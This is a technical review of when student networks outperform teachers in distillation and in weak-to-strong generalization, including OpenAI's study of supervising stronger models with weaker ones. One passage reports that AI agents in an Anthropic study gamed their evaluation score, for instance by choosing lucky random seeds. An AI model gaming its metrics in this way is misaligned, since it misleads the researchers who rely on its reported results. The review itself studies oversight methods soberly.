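Their main experiments used ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The first number in each name is the network's depth, and the second, if there is one, is its width.

| Network | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Student of one network |
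| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.6 |

(The single networks and the students of the ensemble are averages over ten runs.)

The student distilled from the ensemble beats the average teacher by about two points or more in every row. It almost certainly beats the best of the ten teachers too, because the single networks' scores vary by less than half a point. It passes the student ceiling for the same reason a born-again network does. It never matches the ensemble, and recovers 37% to 79% of the ensemble's gain. On CIFAR-10, where all scores are above 93%, the student and the ensemble are nearly tied in several rows.

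The theory predicts that a student of the ensemble recovers nearly the whole gain and a student of one network about half. The measured average for a student of one network is close to half, but a student of the ensemble does much worse than predicted. Depending on the network, a student of one teacher gets 68 to 92% of the improvement that a student of ten gets, and the other nine teachers add between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

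Allen-Zhu and Li also averaged ten students that had all learned from the same ensemble. This raised accuracy by about one to two points, compared with three to five for averaging networks trained on correct labels. Students of one ensemble have largely learned the same features, so averaging them adds less. This is a problem for any plan to distil repeatedly, using each generation of students to teach the next.

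### Merging networks with different specialities

The teachers in an ensemble all recognise the same classes, but by 2019 developers had published many trained networks that recognised different things, often without the labelled data used to train them. A group at Zhejiang University and its collaborators tried to combine such networks into one student using only unlabelled images, and called this knowledge amalgamation. Their first methods required all the teachers to have the same architecture. *Knowledge Amalgamation from Heterogeneous Networks by Common Feature Learning* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement.

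The internal features of two different networks are not comparable. One network may describe a patch of an image with 512 numbers and another with 2,048, and even if the counts matched, the tenth number in one would not correspond to the tenth in the other. Luo and colleagues solve this in two steps. First, each network, including the student, gets its own small layer that recombines its features into 256 numbers. Then a small network, whose weights all the networks share, converts these into 128 numbers in a common feature space, where the student learns to produce features like those of every teacher.

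The loss for each teacher is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of features:

$$\ell = \lVert m_T - m_S \rVert^2, \qquad m_T = \operatorname{mean}_i\, \phi(t_i), \quad m_S = \operatorname{mean}_j\, \phi(s_j)$$

Here $t_i$ and $s_j$ are the teacher's and the student's features in the common space, and $\phi$ maps each feature into a larger space where differences between the two sets of features show up in their averages, $m_T$ and $m_S$. The loss is small when the student's features are distributed like the teacher's. Mapping everything to the same point would also make it small, trivially, so Luo and colleagues add a reconstruction loss, which requires that the teachers' original features can be recovered from the common space.

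The student also learns the teachers' final scores. If one teacher distinguishes 60 breeds of dog and another teacher a different 60, the method puts their scores end to end to make a list of 120, and the student learns to reproduce the whole list for each image. If the teachers share a class, it has two entries during training, which count as one class in testing. The full objective is a weighted sum:

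$$L = \alpha L_{\text{scores}} + (1-\alpha)(L_{\text{features}} + L_{\text{reconstruction}})$$

In the main test, Luo and colleagues split the classes of Stanford Dogs (photographs of 120 breeds) and Caltech 101 (objects in 101 categories) in half and trained one teacher on each half.

| | Stanford Dogs | Caltech 101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher 1 (ResNet-18) | 45.09 | 71.69 |
| Teacher 2 (ResNet-34) | 50.65 | 75.36 |
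| Highest score in the teachers' joined list | 37.90 | 65.99 |
| Plain distillation of the joined list (ResNet-34) | 48.31 | 73.15 |
| Same network trained on true labels (ResNet-34) | 53.03 | 72.53 |
| Amalgamated student (ResNet-34) | 53.80 | 73.69 |

The paper reports that the student outperformed both teachers and a network trained on the true labels. It did so on Stanford Dogs, but on Caltech 101 it scored 1.67 points below teacher 2, though it still beat the network trained on true labels. Its leads over that network were 0.8 and 1.2 points, and without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of these leads is due to chance.

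The student also beat the joined list it had learned from, 53.80 to 37.90 on Stanford Dogs. The paper does not say whether the student chose among all 120 breeds or only the 60 in one half. If it chose among all 120, it corrected many of its teachers' mistakes, much as a network can learn digits from mostly wrong labels. If it chose among only 60, its task was easier than the joined list's, and the comparison means little.

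### More classes, more data or a bigger student?

Each teacher trained only on images from its own half of the classes, while the student trained on images from both halves, about twice as many. This alone can explain much of the student's advantage. On Stanford Dogs, the network trained on the true labels of all the images beat the better teacher by 2.4 points, while the student beat that teacher by 3.2. Ordinary training on the larger set of images would therefore have given about three quarters of the student's lead.

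The student's size also matters. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues merged up to four teachers of different subjects into one ResNet-50, which is larger than all but one of the teachers.

| | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's architecture | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 87.1 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 82.9 |
| Student of two teachers | 84.3 | 78.9 | | |
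| Student of three | 83.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | |
| Student of four | 82.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The student trained on four teachers was more accurate than the three smaller teachers but 4.6 points less accurate than the teacher of its own size. Its mean accuracy over the four subjects was 80.6%, against 79.7% for the teachers, so it exceeded the best-teacher envelope on average. But adding each new teacher lowered the student's accuracy on the subjects it had already learned. In a separate test on Stanford Dogs with one ResNet-50 and one ResNet-34 teacher, changing the student from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, from 78.5% to 83.8%. For the larger student, amalgamation gained only 1.3 points over plain distillation.

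Face recognition results similarly suggest that the student's training data matters. Two teachers each learned to recognise a different group of people, and the models were tested on judging whether two photographs showed the same person. When the student trained on photographs from the same collection as the teachers', it beat the better teacher on all three test sets, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. When it trained on faces from a different collection, it beat the better teacher on one of those sets (98.12% against 97.80%) but fell below it on another (86.36% against 87.27%).

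Shen, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Customizing Student Networks From Heterogeneous Teachers via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation*, ran a cleaner test, because their students trained on images that the teachers had not trained on. They used CelebA, more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" or "wearing lipstick". They divided the training images into six equal parts, trained teachers on five of them and gave the student the sixth without labels. Each teacher learned to predict several attributes, with several teachers covering each one.

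Their method first merges teachers that share an attribute into one network for that attribute, then merges these networks into a single student for all the attributes. For each unlabelled image, the student learns only from the most confident teacher, the one whose prediction has the lowest entropy. It imitates that teacher's intermediate features as well as its scores.

| Attribute | Best teacher | Network for this attribute | Student for all four |
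| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big lips | 68.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Smiling | 88.6 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Mouth slightly open | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Wearing lipstick | 90.4 | 91.7 | 91.8 |

The students beat the best teacher on each of the four attributes, and Shen and colleagues found the same on four attributes of hair. Size does not explain the first-stage results, since the single-attribute networks have about 11 million parameters each, as many as a teacher. The final student has 22 million parameters but does the work of four such networks.

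These gains look real, but they don't show that merging by itself created a new ability. Where the teachers learned from different parts of the labelled data, a student of two or three of them benefits indirectly from more labels than any one teacher had. The natural comparison would be a single network trained on all those labels, which Shen and colleagues do not report. They also report the size of the teachers' ensemble but not its accuracy.

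In their ablation test, they removed parts of the method in turn and found that plain distillation alone gave most of the gain over the best teacher for some attributes. For "brown hair", the best teacher scored 86.7%, plain distillation 87.4% and the full method 88.0%. Choosing the most confident teacher for each image added 0.2 to 0.4 points on the three attributes they tested. On photographs of dogs, birds, aircraft and cars, where two teachers covered each set of classes, the first-stage networks beat the better teacher by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

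Unlabelled data can help even when there is only one teacher. Wang and Yoon describe a method in which a teacher labels new images and a student trains on both the old and new images, with noise added during training. The student generalises better than the teacher, so a student that beats several teachers while training on extra images may do so because of those images.

### Molecules: eight teachers against two

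*Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, October 2025) holds the training data fixed and varies the number of teachers. It studies embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, an image or a molecule so that a small predictor can use them for many tasks. The eight molecular teachers differed in their training and inputs, which included a text notation for molecules, two-dimensional graphs and three-dimensional structures. The student took graphs as input and trained on two million molecules.

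The student has to produce an embedding from which a small add-on network can predict each teacher's embedding. More precisely, the add-on outputs a Gaussian distribution over the teacher's embedding, and the loss is high when the true embedding is improbable under it. Formont and colleagues justify this with a bound on how often the best possible classifier built on the student's embedding disagrees with the best one built on teacher $k$'s:

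$$\Pr(C_S \ne C_{T_k}) \le 1 - e^{-h(T_k \mid S)}$$

The entropy $h(T_k \mid S)$ measures how uncertain the teacher's embedding remains once the student's is known. The bound as written cannot hold in general, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, which would make the probability negative too. The underlying idea, that a student that predicts all the teachers' embeddings well has kept most of what they contain, does not depend on the bound. But this idea only supports matching the teachers and does not explain why a student would do better than them.

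In practice, the student often beat its teachers. Formont and colleagues tested the embeddings on 32 tasks, such as predicting toxicity or how a drug is absorbed. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictor explains, and AUROC is the probability that it ranks a positive case above a negative one.

| Student's teachers | Mean $R^2$, 10 tasks | Mean AUROC, 22 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
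| 3D-Infomax | 0.392 | 0.803 |
| ChemBERTa | 0.405 | 0.801 |
| Both | 0.449 | 0.808 |
| All eight | 0.476 | 0.825 |

All four students trained on the same two million molecules, so the gains come from the teachers, which had learned from different data. Adding molecules made little difference. The student of all eight teachers had an average rank of 3.72 among 15 models (lower is better) when trained on two million molecules, and 3.94 when trained on 250,000. The best teacher, ChemBERTa, averaged 4.79.

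The student therefore beat the best single teacher overall, but ChemBERTa ranked higher on tasks about absorption and how drugs distribute through the body. Beating the best teacher also depended on the loss. Students trained on the same eight teachers with two simpler losses, squared error and cosine similarity, had average ranks of 6.15 and 5.13, both worse than ChemBERTa's.

### Tables: almost nothing from averaging

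Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues found much smaller gains in *Pocket Foundation Models* (May 2026). They used 153 classification datasets of tabular data, such as credit records with a row for each customer. Their teachers were tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that read a dataset's labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. These are accurate but slow, taking 151 to 1,275 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The students were small neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, collections of a few hundred small decision trees that each correct the ones before. The students take one to four milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

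If such a teacher labels the same rows it has just read, it repeats the given labels with more than 99.9% confidence, so the soft labels contain nothing new. To avoid this, Tanna and colleagues divided the rows into five parts and had the teacher label each part after reading only the other four. When they used several teachers, they averaged the teachers' probabilities with equal weights. The students also trained on the true labels, which had a smaller weight than the soft labels. The table shows AUC, the same measure as AUROC, averaged over all datasets.

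| Student | True labels only | Best single teacher | Best combination of teachers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| Small neural network | | 0.846 | 0.852 |

With one teacher, the tree students scored 0.006 to 0.010 above the student ceiling. Adding more teachers improved XGBoost by only 0.0006, which was statistically significant across 153 datasets but too small to matter in practice. For CatBoost, every combination of teachers scored lower than the best single teacher. None of the students came near the best teacher's average of 0.908. XGBoost students beat their teacher on two small datasets, 0.774 against 0.766 and 0.768 against 0.763, but these are single runs.

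The neural networks gained 0.006 from averaging. Tanna and colleagues suggest that a neural student fits a single teacher's probabilities poorly, and that an average of several gives it a smoother target. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only one of the five combinations of teachers produced that gain. Of the others, one scored 0.847 and three scored 0.843, compared with 0.846 for the best single teacher. On five small datasets, neural students trained on true labels alone reached 0.863, while those trained with the full recipe, including soft labels, reached 0.829. Averaging may therefore have reversed part of the loss that the soft labels caused.

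Among the neural networks, too, a better teacher did not always produce a better student, contrary to the paper's claim. The student of the strongest teacher, TabICLv2, scored 0.842, while the students of two weaker teachers scored 0.846 and 0.845.

The tabular results likely differ from the molecular ones partly because the tabular teachers all learned each task from the same rows, while the molecular teachers brought knowledge from different data and kinds of input. Another likely reason is that the tabular students had trouble matching even one teacher. An XGBoost student of TabICLv2 loses 0.026 of its teacher's AUC, so a slightly better target would make little difference. Tanna and colleagues do not report how well the averaged teachers performed, so it is unclear whether averaging failed to produce a better teacher or the students failed to learn from it.

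## Can a student outdo a weaker model that labels its data?

In the merging experiments, the teachers were usually about as capable as the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had small language models label data for much larger ones. They were studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with the small model standing in for the people. The experiment is also a clean test of whether a student can surpass its teacher, because the teacher is weaker and the student gets no true labels.

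### The experiment and its yardstick

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This model is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on true labels instead, which gives the student ceiling.

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family and had the same general architecture and pretraining data, but the computing power used to pretrain them ranged over seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" model here is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

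Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the teacher. In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of images correctly. The student was a newer vision network, with a simple classifier trained on top of it. It scored 74.9% with true labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was

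$$\frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} = 41.5\%$$

### Language, chess and reward modelling

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes/no questions. The students almost always beat their teachers. Even when the smallest teachers were paired with students many orders of magnitude larger, PGR stayed above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student.

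In chess, the models had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR was above 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but near zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, it was lower with larger students.

Reward modelling gave the weakest results. Reward models, which companies use to train chatbots, predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. On the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student.

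### Why the student doesn't simply copy

Training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, mistakes included. With unlimited data, it should do so perfectly, and PGR would be zero. In practice, students copied some of the mistakes, and large students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, although finding that moment requires true labels.

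Larger students, however, repeated the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues tested how much a student's gains depend on not copying these mistakes by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated the teacher's label, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR dropped from about 20% to 0.2%. In another test, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak teacher's. Students trained on these labels ended up far more accurate than the labels, like the network that learned digits from mostly wrong labels. So a student can surpass a weak teacher to the extent that the teacher's mistakes are hard for it to predict.

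The auxiliary confidence loss makes it easier for the student to disagree. For a yes/no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ the teacher's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives high probability to what the target favours. This is the same as training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the teacher says 0.4 and the student 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value Burns and colleagues used for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$, and the student hardly moves. They raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero early in training, so that the student first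 learned something from the teacher.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The loss also sets its rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers in known proportions.

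Different methods worked for the other two tasks, and none worked in all three settings. In chess, training a medium model on the small model's labels, then a larger model on the medium model's labels, improved PGR. For reward modelling, first fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the chatbot answers, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 points to PGR.

### Tests on open models

Later groups repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used OpenAI's published code to train Qwen-14B (14 billion parameters) on labels from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The table shows PGR in percent.

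| Teacher | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Plain fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | Selective labels | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Plain fine-tuning | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective labels | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

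Plain fine-tuning always gave a positive PGR, so the basic effect holds up, but it is often small. The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases and left the student worse than its teacher in one. It also did poorly when the test questions differed in kind from the training questions. For text classification with such a shift, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a PGR of 10.9% for plain fine-tuning and 0.5% for the confidence loss with Llama models, and 30.4% and 17.6% with Qwen models.

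Whether PGR falls as the gap between teacher and student widens seems to depend on the task and the models. It fell in OpenAI's chess experiment and rose on the language tasks. In the table above, BoolQ is the only dataset on which the much weaker GPT-2 was clearly the worse teacher for plain fine-tuning. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which is about training models to give answers that people prefer, reports that a student with 7 billion parameters gained more from a teacher of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion. But a larger student also made better use of a teacher of a given size.

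### Choosing which weak labels to use

Burns and colleagues tried to filter out harmful weak labels by keeping only those the teacher was most confident about. This helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy.

Lang and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a given question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This method had the highest PGR in every column of the table, but its classifier trains on true answers from another dataset, ARC, which the other methods don't use. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, training the classifier alongside the student without using it to select labels raised PGR on SciQ from 44.8% to 64.4%, so much of the gain there may come from the extra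 training rather than the selection.

The classifier also has to work on tasks it has not trained on. After training on ARC, it was fairly good at identifying which SciQ questions the student could answer, with an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 0.48, which is no better than chance, although Lang and colleagues describe the classifier as generalising to mathematics.

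*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small network to estimate the probability that a teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal activations at the last token of the answer. This network, too, needs true labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same format. The student then trains only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be right. In the table, "unselected" means a sample of weak labels chosen without regard to these ratings, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

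| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Unselected weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

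On the knowledge questions and in mathematics, students trained on trusted weak labels came close to those trained on true labels. In chess, the Qwen student whose teacher solved only 6.9% of puzzles passed the student ceiling, but the ceiling model had trained on a different selection of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues put true labels on the same trusted puzzles, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's labels, so the selection of puzzles explains most of the lead. The labels may explain a small part, because some moves that the dataset marks as wrong are as good as the official answer or better.

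They also repeated the process along a chain of Qwen models, each teaching the next larger one. With trusted labels, the 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without this selection of labels, the chain gained only one point.

### Mathematics and current models

The mathematics result is notable because the student has to produce a worked solution rather than choose an option. The student trained by reinforcement learning on problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with the teacher's answers in place of the correct ones. The teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 4.3% of the AIME contest problems used for testing, and even its most trusted labels were right only 69% of the time. The student could still learn from these labels, likely because wrong ones do little harm. The student is rewarded only when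 its answer matches the label, and it rarely arrives at the same wrong number as the teacher.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, tested a student on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. The teacher was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and the best method reached 97%.

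This number probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions and see their PGR as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents gamed the score in several ways, including picking lucky random seeds. Wen and colleagues also tried two methods on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, while the other failed on programming. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

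### Did the student already have the ability?

The main objection to reading these results as new capability is that pretraining had already taught the large student model to answer science questions, and that the weak labels only showed it which task to do and how to format its answers. Burns and colleagues largely agree, arguing that the teacher only has to elicit what the student has already learned.

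PGR can't settle the question. The top of its scale is the student's score after fine-tuning on true labels, which may itself be mostly elicitation. The bottom is the teacher's score, not the student's score before training. In the first row of the table above, OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% before any training and the teacher scored 43.1%, which already corresponds to a PGR of 81%. Training on unselected weak labels added less than one point of accuracy and raised the PGR to 83%.

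Several other results support the objection:

- In OpenAI's chess experiment, students of much weaker teachers sometimes did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning at all.
- On seven language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly answered examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels.
- One of the agents' methods at Anthropic, with a PGR of 93%, finds a direction in the student's internal activations that separates good answers from bad ones without using any labels. The method can't tell which end of the direction is "good", so it asks the weak labels, although it uses them for some of the training as well.
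- The method that failed on programming relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

If the labels only identified the task, their accuracy should hardly matter, yet it does. In OpenAI's language experiments, PGR rose with the size of the teacher, and prompts with weakly labelled examples worked less well than prompts with correctly labelled ones. For OLMo2-13B, replacing unselected weak labels with trusted ones raised accuracy from 74.7% to 80.9%. One could answer that bad labels identify the wrong task, namely imitating a weak model, which fits the finding that students copy some of the teacher's mistakes. But then the labels do more than identify the task, since they also affect how much of its ability the student shows.

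Fine-tuning on weak labels also changes the student internally. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the largest models' activations, using true labels. Accuracy was 72% without any prior fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fully fine-tuning the models on true labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, so it did more than change the format of the student's answers.

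Other experiments address the possibility that the student had seen the test material during pretraining. The vision network in the photograph experiment had learned from images without labels, so it could not have memorised the class names, yet it still beat AlexNet by 7.6 points. This rules out recall there, but not elicitation, because the classifier used visual features the network had already learned. The chess students scored zero before training, which seems to be stronger evidence against elicitation, though they may have failed mainly because they did not give moves in the required form.

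The best evidence for a real gain is the improvement over the untrained student. Qwen3-14B gained 6.6 points on the knowledge questions from unselected weak labels, and Qwen3-8B gained 7.1 points on AIME. But the teachers got nearly half of the knowledge questions and almost all of the AIME problems wrong, so they are unlikely to have supplied the missing knowledge. Training on their labels probably made the students more reliable at things they could already do some of the time. To show that a student learned to solve new problems, researchers would need to find ones that it solves after training but never solved in many attempts before. In *Solving Without Stopping*, where the teacher was stronger than its students, such problems made up only a small part of the gain.

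Two studies from 2026 suggest that the student's earlier training matters more than the weak supervision. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with scarce data or unreliable rewards instead of a weak teacher. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed to generalise under these conditions until it had trained on more text from the subject and on worked reasoning. A weak teacher can therefore bring out a large model's abilities, but the large model needs pretraining first.

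## How far past a weak teacher can a student go, and why?

Experiments with weak teachers show how much a student gains, but they can't isolate the cause because a large pretrained student differs from its teacher in so many ways. Theorists have looked for the cause in models simple enough to solve exactly. In most of these models, the teacher and the student each predict a number, and the error is the mean squared difference from the true value.

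### The student gains at least as much as it disagrees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat a pretrained model as a fixed way of turning an input into a list of features. Fine-tuning only chooses how to combine the features into an answer. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_T$ the teacher and $f_S$ the student, and measure how far apart two functions are by

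$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\,(f(x)-g(x))^2$$

The student trains on unlimited teacher labels, so it becomes the function closest to the teacher among those it can represent. The theorem makes two assumptions about this set of functions. It must contain the truth, and it must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a network satisfies the second assumption, because averaging two linear functions gives another linear function. Then

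$$d(f_S, f^*) \le d(f_T, f^*) - d(f_S, f_T)$$

The last term, called the misfit, is the error that remains when the student has fitted the teacher's labels as well as it can. The student beats the teacher by at least that amount, and the teacher can be any function.

The proof treats each function as a point, with $d$ as the squared distance between points. The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the set. Because the set is convex, it contains the line segment from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step along this segment would reach a point closer to the teacher, which is impossible because the student is already the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance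 from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

Suppose the truth is $y = 2x$, the inputs 1 and 2 are equally common, and the student can represent only straight lines through the origin. The teacher answers 5 for both inputs, and the line that best fits these answers is $y = 3x$.

| Input | Truth | Teacher | Student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

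The teacher's error is $(9+1)/2 = 5$, the misfit is $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$, and the student's error is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student is better on average but worse on the second input. It avoids only the errors it cannot represent. If the teacher had answered 4 and 8, the student would have copied it perfectly and gained nothing.

Real features rarely represent the truth exactly. If the best possible student has an error of $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which can be larger than the gain. Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on predicting properties of molecules, with a 12-layer student and two-layer teachers of eight different widths. The gain followed the misfit closely. On one dataset, though, the students' errors, about 1.1 to 1.2, were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple inequality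 allows. The student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit was smallest also had the lowest true error. Comparing this difference could help someone choose among several students, although calculating the teacher's error requires true labels.

A student's disagreement with its teacher, called misfit, is a good sign only if the student has the better features. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of the weak and strong models, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The same happened without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the smaller teacher then learned better features than the larger student.

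In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a loss based on KL divergence, under an added assumption about the models' confidence. For classification, they also prove that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. Training reduces the misfit, so the more closely the student fits the teacher's labels, the less it can improve on the teacher.

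### Four ways to leave errors behind

A large neural network can represent almost any error its teacher makes, so something other than limited capacity must stop it from copying them all. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, note that earlier proofs rely on the student having greater capacity than the teacher, stronger regularisation or early stopping. They suggest that a limited number of training points could also be a cause.

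In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks in which only the second layer trains. The first layer keeps its random starting weights, so each of its units computes a random feature of the input. The teacher has few units and learns from unlimited correct data, so its only errors come from having too few features. The student has many more units and can represent the truth much better, but it can also represent the teacher's errors. If it trains for long enough, its predictions end up matching the teacher's, so the extra capacity helps here only if training stops early.

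**Early stopping.** Gradient descent learns some parts of a function faster than others. Any function can be split into components, and $\psi_i$ measures how strongly the student's features express component $i$. After training for a time $t$, a very wide student has learned a share $1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$ of the teacher's component $i$.

Suppose the truth has size 1 on a strong component ($\psi = 1$) and 0 on a weak one ($\psi = 0.01$). The teacher has only one feature, which mixes the two, and its best fit is 0.8 on the strong component and 0.4 on the weak one. Its squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$.

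| Training time | Strong component (truth: 1) | Weak component (truth: 0) | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| 7 | 0.799 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Unlimited | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

At time 7, the student has learned nearly all of the teacher's signal and very little of its error, so the student's error is about a fifth of the teacher's. Burns and colleagues' large students showed a similar rise and fall. Early stopping works only if the truth lies mostly in the components the student learns quickly. If the truth lay in the weak component, stopping early would discard the signal and keep the error.

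**Stronger regularisation.** Ridge regression discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the loss, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data, the student then keeps a share $\psi_i/(\psi_i+\lambda)$ of each of the teacher's components. In the same example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.04$ keeps 96% of the strong component and 20% of the weak one, which gives an error of 0.060. Moniri and Hassani proved in 2025 that stronger regularisation in the student can make up for too small a penalty in the teacher's training.

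The training algorithm can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which processes one example at a time and leaves some noise in the result. A student trained this way can filter out part of its teacher's noise, even when the two are the same size.

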